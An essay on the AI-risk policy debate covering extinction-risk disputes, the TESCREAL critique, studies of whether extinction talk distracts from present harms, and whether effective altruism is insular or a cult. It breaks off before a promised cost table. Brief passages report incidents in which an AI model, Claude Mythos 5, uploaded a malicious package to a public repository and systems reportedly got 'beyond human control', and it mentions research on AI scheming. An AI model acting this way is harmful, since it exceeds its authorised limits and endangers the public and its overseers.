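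The dispute flared up again in September 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong, and that working in it makes them less reliable on the subject.

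Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more technical objection. According to the institute, she separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction, and points to established methods of risk assessment. An engineer assessing a reactor starts with a particular design, lists the ways it could fail and estimates how likely each one is. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor anyone else's figure is based on a comparable analysis.

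A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. The best reply, in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Critics would therefore need evidence that the probability of extinction is tiny, and showing that the evidence for extinction is weak isn't enough. They don't have the kind of risk analysis done for nuclear reactors either.

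In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) instead replies by comparing the two sides' track records. He used to believe the critics who called AI a con. He now thinks they have been wrong for a decade, that the people warning of catastrophe have been right, and that AI is five months ahead of their scariest predictions.

Bregman is right that many skeptics underestimated AI. But the successful predictions were about what AI would be able to do, and predictions of extinction haven't yet been tested. Correctly predicting that cars will get faster doesn't show how many people will die in them. The forecasters' track record is a good reason to take their warnings seriously, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of the probability of extinction.

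### Who is responsible?

Gebru and colleagues also object when people talk about AI "escaping" or "deceiving", as if nobody had built it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. If a newspaper reports that an algorithm denied somebody's benefits, readers may forget that an official chose the algorithm and could switch it off.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, supports the concern. It finds that organizations that describe AI in human terms may overstate its independence and obscure the decisions of the people around it. But it calls for more evidence on whether such language causes people to worry about the wrong risks.

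The incidents of 2026 are a good test of this objection because both descriptions fit them. AI Now's Boyan Milanov blames the companies for failing to follow standard cybersecurity practice. Jason Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, says it takes "mental gymnastics" to read the companies' reports alongside their leaders' statements. The leaders disclosed that some AI had already gotten beyond human control, then warned weeks later that this might happen one day.

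Anthropic's staff connected a test to the internet by mistake, but nobody told Claude Mythos 5 to upload a malicious package to a public repository. A company that refuses to discuss what its model did can't stop it from happening again. Describing the model as an agent doesn't excuse its maker, either. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for it because the dog can act on its own.

The laws that the catastrophic-risk camp has promoted, such as California's SB 53, also put duties on companies, not on models. So the objection works well against careless language and against executives who talk as if AI were the weather. It works less well against people who want to regulate those executives. (Critics also suspect that the warnings help AI companies, which is a separate charge.)

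### Future people and present ones

Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. Their statement lists people who should have a say in AI policy, including immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatized by filtering AI's output, and artists whose work companies have taken. None of them benefits if a donor values a tiny cut in extinction risk above anything that could be done for them.

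Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term "deferred justice" for making fairness wait until somebody has dealt with the speculative risks, which may never happen. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argues that if the goal is paradise for trillions of people, it is hard to say what would be off limits in pursuing it.

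Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* probably gives the best answer. Most people already care about future generations, or they wouldn't accept higher gas prices to limit climate change. Large EA funders also divide their money between present and future people. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years doesn't need a special philosophy to worry, because most of the victims would be people who are already alive.

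The earlier comparison between an AI program and a road-safety program supports Brennan here, since the AI program came out ahead when only living Americans were counted. The bills in Congress don't depend on longtermism either. Even Anthropic's leaked draft covers disasters far smaller than extinction.

Still, the philosophy affected which causes got money. 80,000 Hours scored a 1% cut in extinction risk as equal in value to ending extreme poverty, and people in extreme poverty might reasonably question who agreed to that. Brennan's defense is more convincing for the policies than for the priorities of the donors who funded them.

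### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres see longtermism as the latest in a family of ideas they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism (using technology to radically enhance humans), extropianism (an organized form of transhumanism from around 1990), singularitarianism (the belief that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human ability), cosmism (colonizing and re-engineering space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argued that these ideas drive the race to build AGI and have roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

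Part of this is well documented. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Many of the same people have also been involved in several of the movements in the acronym. Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru. Bostrom took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

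*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's other evidence. They quote discriminatory remarks by prominent figures and point to a widespread fascination with IQ. Bostrom apologized in 2023 for a racist email he had sent to an extropian mailing list in 1996. Gebru and Torres also list billionaires who have funded these causes, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Finally, they argue that hoping for utopia and fearing apocalypse rest on the same belief, that AGI will decide humanity's future.

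There is also good evidence for some of the influence. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI and helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously.

Critics reply that Gebru and Torres argue by association. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects that this kind of argument could discredit anything. The effective altruist who wrote it doesn't know what about half of the seven ideologies in the acronym are, and traces effective altruism to MacAskill and Ord, not to eugenics. Statistics is a useful comparison because Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of the subject, were committed eugenicists, yet people don't reject its methods for that reason.

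Brennan, a more careful critic, agrees that the label helps outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would think Republicans and Democrats agree about nearly everything. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

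Jaiswal says that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working on AGI shares these views. Their claim is about what drives the race as a whole, but this is where they have the least evidence. In her own statement on the pause letter, Gebru blamed the race on "the profit motive", which explains why Amazon and Meta joined it better than cosmism does. A reasonable reading is that people from these circles helped start the race and that money now keeps it going.

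The paper's most useful argument is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, which is true whether or not the paper is right about eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what it has to carry, but a chatbot's users may ask it for medical advice, computer code or a eulogy. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose. Oddly, this puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to most AI companies, since all three oppose building AGI.

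### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The most common objection, and the easiest to test, is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 3,000 split between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

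One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

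The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, a few results will look significant by luck, so the last column shows whether each result stayed significant after a correction for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
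| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

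The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which the distraction argument predicts. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect did not appear again in the larger third study, so it was probably a fluke, but the paper's title slightly overstates the evidence.

The experiments also have a more basic limit, because participants read a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, which is quite different from years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a senator with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose between them. Hoes herself, in comments published by the University of Zurich, concluded only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language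 Models* likewise concludes that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Money, staff and bills

Grants for work on present-day harms show little sign of being crowded out by talk of extinction. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after extinction had been in the news for months. Its support for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Groups of foundations made much larger pledges later in 2023 and in 2025.

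Coefficient Giving spends several times as much as these foundations, but it is hard to argue that it took money from the researchers they fund. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in AI safety, their money would more likely go to malaria nets or chicken welfare than to DAIR. The foundations might have given even more if nobody had mentioned extinction, but the records contain no evidence of this.

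Academic research shows a similar balance. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,959 were only about ethics, 2,874 only about safety and 609 about both. Much safety research appears outside conferences, as preprints and blog posts, so the true balance may lean toward safety, but ethics research has clearly not disappeared.

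The critics' claim about staff time is the hardest to check, because nobody seems to have counted how congressional aides divide their hours. But the critics may be right. The catastrophic-risk camp paid for fellows and think-tank experts on a scale the present-harms camp couldn't match, and an office with only one AI specialist will tend to hear about whatever that specialist knows best.

The critics' best evidence comes from government institutions. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt mainly with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech. A month later, *Wired* reported that the American institute had dropped fairness, responsible AI and even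 safety from its instructions to research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias". The American institute kept testing models for dangers to national security.

When governments cut back on AI safety, they kept testing for weapons and hacking risks but dropped most work on fairness. The Trump administration disliked work on discrimination for its own reasons and would very likely have dropped it anyway. But the catastrophic-risk camp had helped establish a kind of AI safety that a government could keep while dropping everything about civil rights.

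The legislative record is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. They note that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. They also cite the sections of Biden's executive order that address present harms.

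Uuk works at FLI, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but the evidence is easy to check. California is a good example for Uuk's side. The executive order is a weaker one, because only its provisions on dangerous models bound developers directly. Uuk and his co-authors also concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about present harm might spend money removing prejudice from training data, which may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

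The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms fails as a general claim about the public, donors or legislatures. It is more plausible for particular institutions with a small staff and a single agenda.

Attention might even flow in the opposite direction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They found more promise in talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear catastrophe need the present-harms camp's subjects more than that camp needs theirs.

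### Working together

The camps have cooperated most on laws that constrain companies, which they can support for different reasons. In California, Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on poverty and corporate power, co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 with organizations focused on AI safety. Both bills included a plan for a public computing cluster, which would give researchers outside the big companies the computing power they need. But some people concerned mainly with present harms opposed SB 1047.

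The attempt to block state AI laws in 2025 drew many more groups into the debate. According to the AI Now Institute, Kak testified against the ban to a House committee that May. Americans for Responsible Innovation also lobbied against it. The ban would have made state laws on both hiring software and frontier models unenforceable, so each camp had something to lose. The Senate rejected it 99–1. Consumer groups also signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate on catastrophic risk.

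The two sides agreed on company liability even while attacking each other. In its pause letter, FLI asked for liability for harm caused by AI, and Gebru and colleagues replied that builders should be accountable for what their products generate. They also endorsed the letter's call for ways to label synthetic media.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The Tech Justice Law Project, which works on present harms, helped bring the case. The Center for Humane Technology, whose founders have also publicized researchers' fears of extinction, advised on it. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the lawsuit proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. Such a precedent could help grieving parents now and also make companies more careful with much more dangerous models later.

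### Attempts to join the two fields

Researchers have been slower to cooperate than campaigners have. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, so most of those connections would disappear if a few authors stopped working across the two fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found more indifference than hostility between AI ethics and AI safety research. They used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers, split almost equally between the two fields, and checked a sample themselves. About 95% didn't engage seriously with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked it, and 59 tried to build a real connection. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to attack. Safety papers were more likely to mention ethics, but usually only in passing.

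The same study found that AI safety and AI ethics research share many problems. Researchers in both fields want to know why a model gives a particular answer, complain about misleading benchmarks, and think governments are doing too little. Their work overlaps most often on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. A safety researcher may have a method for training a model to follow a set of values, while an ethics researcher asks who chose those values and whether one set could ever be fair to everyone.

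Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work on such problems together without first settling their philosophical differences. That seems sensible, as those differences have hardly changed since 2023. Roytburg and Miller similarly propose joint research programs and conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is trying to provide such a conference, and held its first in 2025.

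Some researchers go further and question whether the two kinds of harm are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems could make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, a country that can't agree on basic facts may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis worse. Kasirzadeh developed a related idea in a 2025 paper on "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock makes them collapse. On this view, an official who works on disinformation or concentrated power is also working to prevent extinction. This is an appealing way to reconcile the two camps, but as with other arguments about extinction, nobody can say how much any given harm adds to the risk.

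### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are probably the hardest policy issue to agree on. A developer can't take one back after releasing it, which alarms people who worry about engineered viruses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers study open-weight models mainly as a source of misuse, while ethics researchers focus more on who is accountable and liable for them.

Many people in the present-harms camp see advantages in openness. An outside researcher can examine an open-weight model for bias without asking the company's permission, and a small business or university can use it without depending on Google or OpenAI. Restricting open models could leave the most powerful AI with the few companies the camp already distrusts. Mitchell works at Hugging Face, which hosts such models, so she has both expertise and a stake in the question.

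The camp isn't united, however. In 2024 Whittaker, West and the researcher David Gray Widder argued in *Nature* that "open" AI does little to weaken the dominance of big technology companies, because those companies still control the computing power and much of the data. They also doubted that publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders understand it.

Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to study the question, and in July 2024 the department recommended monitoring open-weight models for signs of danger but not restricting them yet, because it lacked enough evidence that the risks outweighed the benefits. The recommendation left open how much evidence would be enough, and the camps would disagree about that. A safety researcher would want the government to act before anyone misused a model to cause mass death, while many ethics researchers would want proof that the model added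 to what people could already do.

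## Is the movement insular or a cult?

Some critics object less to the arguments about catastrophe than to the people who make them. They call the movement insular or a cult, and the two charges often get mixed up. Members of an insular group share backgrounds, funders, friends and assumptions, so they may not notice when they are all wrong. Many policy circles in Washington fit that description. Hardly any are cults, whose members lose much of their freedom to disagree or leave.

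There is good evidence that effective altruism is insular, especially the part that works on AI. The cult charge fits a few small groups on the edge of the Bay Area rationalist scene, but not the movement as a whole, and least of all its people in Washington.

### Who the members are

Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,078 effective altruists in 2024. About 69% were men, 75% were white and a quarter were vegan. About 70% leaned left, while 4.5% leaned right. Their average age was 32. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Forlini notes that a group like this is easy to caricature as elitist.

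Nobody has a list of all effective altruists, so nobody can check how well the respondents represent them. The survey team suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. The makeup of respondents has changed slowly. In 2014, 76% were men and the average age was 27.

Some of the gender imbalance comes from recruiting in fields such as computer science, where women earn only about a fifth of US degrees. The political imbalance probably matters more in Washington. Only about one member in 22 was on the right, so when Republicans took control of the government in 2025, the movement had few people who could make its case to them as fellow conservatives.

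### Living and working together

In early 2023 *Time* interviewed more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. Several described a Bay Area scene in which the same people worked, lived and slept together, often in polyamorous relationships. About a third of the residents of one San Francisco house were effective altruists, who lived alongside AI researchers and startup founders and regularly hosted the movement's events. A former EA data scientist guessed that 30% of the movement was polyamorous, but there were no data on this.

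The professional ties are easier to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* uses METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It grew out of an organization founded by Paul Christiano, who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

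These ties didn't stop METR from criticizing Anthropic's 2026 risk report. But a Senate aide who wants a second opinion on Anthropic will often get it from someone with friends or former colleagues at the company.

Insularity can also distort research. Transformer cites a paper that compares studies of "scheming" by AI models with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. The paper takes the danger of scheming seriously, but raises the concern that most reports of it come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect very powerful AI soon.

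Outside reviewers might catch such mistakes, but many safety researchers skip formal peer review and post their work on LessWrong or as preprints. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has collected reasons that researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places. One was plainly insular: "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

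In a reply published by Transformer, a reader objected that most scholars in MATS, the field's main training program, do publish at major conferences. The reader also thought the criticism applied much less to AI governance research. That may be right, since people who write about export controls or audits have to persuade officials who don't read LessWrong.

### A study of the culture

The most detailed academic study of this world is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people interested in these ideas. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Sam Bankman-Fried's money made her want to find out what the cluster might become.

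Her team began with the projects that Bankman-Fried's Future Fund supported. It then analyzed four activities through which the community recruits people and produces knowledge: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The team concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what is true.

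According to Ahmed and her colleagues, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and chooses a career in AI safety. She then takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers on the same forums where she was recruited. She can go through all of these steps without having to persuade anyone who doubts that AI could be catastrophic.

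Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that recruits came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read the same few books. She found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists. Some people wore the movement's merchandise while telling her they just liked the community.

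She also mentioned the researcher Mollie Gleiberman's comparison of effective altruism to the Federalist Society, the network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Like effective altruism, the Federalist Society finds students early, introduces them to mentors and helps their careers, and its members have changed American law. Its opponents describe it as powerful and closed, but seldom as a cult.

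Ahmed and her colleagues describe well how the community works, but they chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so their study offers little evidence of how unusual it is. The present-harms camp also has its own shared reading, funders and career paths. The AI Now Institute's links to Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission are one example.

The study also came from a fairly close circle. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the special issue it appeared in, told Hendrix that she had asked around for unpublished work on power in AI and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. She and her co-editor thought computing conferences had been too quick to reject such work as negative.

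Ahmed has since become more worried about how outsiders see the community. She said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that around a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Readers may take their views for expert consensus.

### Criticism from inside

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge published "Democratising Risk". They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method, and that one "techno-utopian" approach dominated the field. Both worked in the field and agreed with parts of longtermism.

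Cremer then described on the movement's forum what writing the paper had been like. Cremer and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they seemed likely to disagree. Some reviewers argued carefully and improved the paper. Others accused the two of bad intentions, and some senior scholars tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Several people thanked them privately but asked not to be named.

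William MacAskill replied under the post that it pained him to hear this, and he offered to fund other critics. The next year, the movement held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best criticism of its ideas and institutions. Few political movements do anything like this, though funders of criticism also have some influence over which criticism people write.

Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified, and they didn't name the people who had pressed them. But researchers who believe that a donor will punish dissent will keep quiet whether or not they are right. This is a drawback of having so few donors. In biology or economics, someone who offends one foundation can apply to another or to the government.

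The movement seems better at inviting criticism than at acting on it. Cremer wanted structural changes, including protection for whistleblowers, open records of how leaders make funding decisions, and the breakup of large funding bodies. The later forum post *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows?* expresses surprise at how little members discussed her proposals, even after FTX collapsed.

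Some of the pressure has nothing to do with money. In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a member with a background in mathematics and computer science admits to avoiding any conclusion about AI risk for fear of deciding that it didn't matter, though nobody had threatened this person. People who get their friends and sense of purpose from a shared belief have good reasons not to examine it too closely, and they would still have those reasons if a foundation were broken up.

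### How much they disagree

Defenders point out that effective altruists disagree constantly and in public. Ballan reports that over a third of respondents to the 2024 survey thought climate change deserved close to top priority, while about as many thought it should get little or no money. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, also found that the field is more divided than outsiders may think.

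Some of these divisions affect policy. The blogger aog distinguishes two influential clusters in *aog's Shortform*. One, around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, LessWrong and the campaign group PauseAI, thinks catastrophe is likely and wants to pause or stop AI development. The other, which includes METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic, works on technical ways to make AI safer. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October 2026, some of its angriest critics were people outsiders regard as part of the same movement. Some Horizon fellows have also written essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

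Defenders can also say that clustering is normal. Academics marry each other so often that they have a name for the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place, the "two-body problem". aog argues that small scenes with a shared framework are more likely to come up with new ideas, because members can build on thoughts that outsiders would reject immediately. AI safety may be an example, since most academics dismissed it as fringe until recently.

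Disagreement among seventeen experts on AI safety is good evidence against a party line, but weaker evidence against insularity. They can disagree bitterly about how to prevent a catastrophe, but they all chose a career in preventing one. An official who hears the same warning from a think tank, a fellow and an outside tester should therefore ask whether the three reached it independently.

### Sexual misconduct

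Seven women told *Time* in 2023 that men connected to effective altruism had subjected them to misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. Most of the alleged incidents took place in the Bay Area. The women blamed the movement's mostly male membership, its mixing of work and sex, and a habit of treating accusations as probability problems. Residents of a San Francisco house had used a shared document to estimate the odds that any of them was living with someone who had done something horrible. Most of the women wanted to stay anonymous because so few people controlled the good jobs.

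Julia Wise, who handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, said she received about 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She questioned how many were the movement's fault, given that anyone can call themselves an effective altruist. Nobody can say whether misconduct is more common in the movement than elsewhere, because there is no membership list or comparison group.

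There is better evidence about how the movement's institutions responded, and it isn't flattering. One woman had described an influential man who arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, put her up in his own home and made a sexual remark to her. Effective Ventures, which was the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, identified him in its *EV UK board statement on Owen's resignation* as Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of its own board. The woman reported him to Wise in 2021. Wise spoke to him and some of his colleagues, and he apologized to the woman, but he stayed on the board until February 2023, after the article came out. Wise later apologized for not handling the case better. Effective Ventures hired a law firm to examine both his conduct and how Wise's team handled it, according to its *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*.

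A later case suggests that the Centre for Effective Altruism had not learned enough. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, a former employee writes that a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualized account of her rape, which had happened outside work. Senior managers, including the chief executive, received it and did nothing for about nine months. By the end, at least 11 of the organization's roughly 50 people had access to it.

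An outside lawyer found in October 2025 that the document amounted to harassment. The organization still expected her to work in the same office as its author, so she resigned and appealed. A second investigator found that it was sexual harassment under British law and that the employer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The colleague then left, the chief executive apologized in writing, and she received a settlement that left her free to publish her account. She can't tell whether the findings or her plan to write publicly led to these outcomes.

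She criticizes her former colleagues for deferring to senior people and assuming that everyone in the group means well. She says she still likes effective altruism and uses its charity recommendations.

### Applying the tests for a cult

Several of the women used the word "cult" or "cult-like". Sociologists mostly avoid "cult" because it has become an insult, and prefer "new religious movement" or, for groups that dominate their members' lives, "high-control group". The sociologist Janja Lalich kept the word but defined it in *Bounded Choice* (2004), a study of the Heaven's Gate sect and a Marxist party in California she had once belonged to. She looked for four features that work together: a charismatic leader whom members feel bound to obey, a belief system that explains everything and promises salvation, formal rules and punishments, and social pressure to conform. When all four are strong,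 she argued, members can hardly imagine leaving.

Effective altruism has no cult leader. MacAskill is famous within the movement but can't give orders, and Dustin Moskovitz has power because of his money, not because anyone worships him. Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest, at least among rationalists, but many people who grew up reading his work now work for the AI companies he wants governments to stop.

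The cult comparison fits the movement's beliefs better. People who think AI will decide humanity's fate within a few years, and that they may help save humanity, believe something much like a salvation story. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view the AI safety community as suspiciously as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People can also use such beliefs to excuse bad behavior. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes a 2023 article about a woman whose peers dismissed misconduct by male leaders as a minor flaw compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse.

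But many effective altruists don't hold these beliefs, and believing that disaster is coming doesn't make a group a cult, since climate scientists believe this too. Whether people can change their minds matters more, and in this movement they often do. Joe Carlsmith soon revised his estimate of the risk from AI, and many members have switched their main cause since joining.

The movement has little formal control over its members. As Wise told *Time*, it has no official leadership structure, no roster and no formal process for complaints. The Centre for Effective Altruism can keep people out of its conferences but has little other power over people it doesn't employ. In the misconduct cases, institutions mostly disciplined people too little, which also suggests weak control.

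Social pressure is much stronger, as Cremer and Kemp's experience shows. When Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, a member in San Francisco, posted about harassment on the movement's forum in 2022, one commenter wrote that her post would "pollute the epistemic environment". She took the post down. This kind of pressure exists in many professions and churches, but it was worse here because the people applying it saw themselves as unusually rational.

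How isolated members are and how much they would lose by leaving depend largely on their role in the movement. A nurse in Ohio who gives 10% of her income to malaria charities can stop tomorrow and lose nothing, since the pledge isn't legally binding. A safety researcher in Berkeley might lose a job, a home, a partner and most of his friends. People do leave despite such losses. Gopalakrishnan left and spoke to a national magazine, and Émile Torres has built a career on attacking the movement.

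Members of the movement who work in Washington would be hard to isolate. A Horizon fellow works for a senator or an agency and spends the day with people who have never heard of longtermism. The leaders of several AI-risk groups, including Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Colson, have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Critics may suspect them of hiding their loyalties, but they don't act as if they fear being expelled from the movement.

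### The groups that come closer

Leverage Research, which Geoff Anders founded in 2011, had far more of Lalich's features of a cult. It helped organize some of the movement's first conferences. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in 2021 that people there held long sessions to examine one another's psychology, often with someone senior in charge, and looked up to Anders as a philosopher of world-historical importance. The group she described broke up in 2019.

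The violent case is the group that journalists call the Zizians, after the blogger known as Ziz. Police and reporters have linked it to six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including those of a US Border Patrol agent and two of the group's members. Several Zizians had been part of the rationalist scene but had turned against it by 2019, when police arrested four of them at a protest outside a rationalist retreat.

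Nothing public connects the Zizians to the think tanks or fellowships in Washington, and it is unfair to use them as evidence about people who write memos on chip exports. It is harder to explain why the rationalist scene attracted several such groups. One plausible reason is that the scene encouraged clever young people to follow arguments to strange conclusions and told them the stakes were enormous. Most still had ordinary jobs and skeptical friends to hold them back, but the Zizians had cut themselves off from both.

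### A cult of the builders?

Critics also use the word "cult" for people on the other side of the policy fight. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes a "cult of AI" among the billionaires and companies racing to build superintelligence. She includes effective altruism among the related beliefs behind it, but her main example is Elon Musk. In her account, believers expect machines to solve all of humanity's problems, hope to upload their minds and merge with the machines, and consider it a moral duty to build them as fast as possible.

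Her essay is a polemic, and it shows that the word "cult" explains little when it refers only to a belief. People who share the belief can want opposite policies, as Musk and Yudkowsky do. Maréchal calls the whole set of ideas "bonkers", but the psychology of those who expect machines to surpass people can't settle whether it will happen.

By Lalich's tests, the AI companies aren't cults either. Their employees regularly leave, often to start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. But some of those employees have faced a more formal penalty for speaking out than effective altruism ever imposed on its members. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars in some cases.

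## Does warning of catastrophe serve the AI companies?

Critics who call effective altruism a cult assume that its members mean what they say. Other critics think the members' sincerity hardly matters, because talk of catastrophe makes money for the companies that build AI.

Critics of effective altruism mainly allege regulatory capture, in which companies get rules shaped to serve them instead of restraining them. People who want to pause AI development make nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has too many friends and too much money in AI companies to restrain them. The evidence for capture is mixed. The movement's ties to AI companies are well documented, but it is harder to show that they have changed what the movement does.

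### How a safety rule can help a big company

Suppose a law makes every developer of large AI models write a safety plan, hire auditors and protect its models from theft. Suppose also that this costs $20 million a year whatever the company's size. Here is what three imaginary companies would pay:

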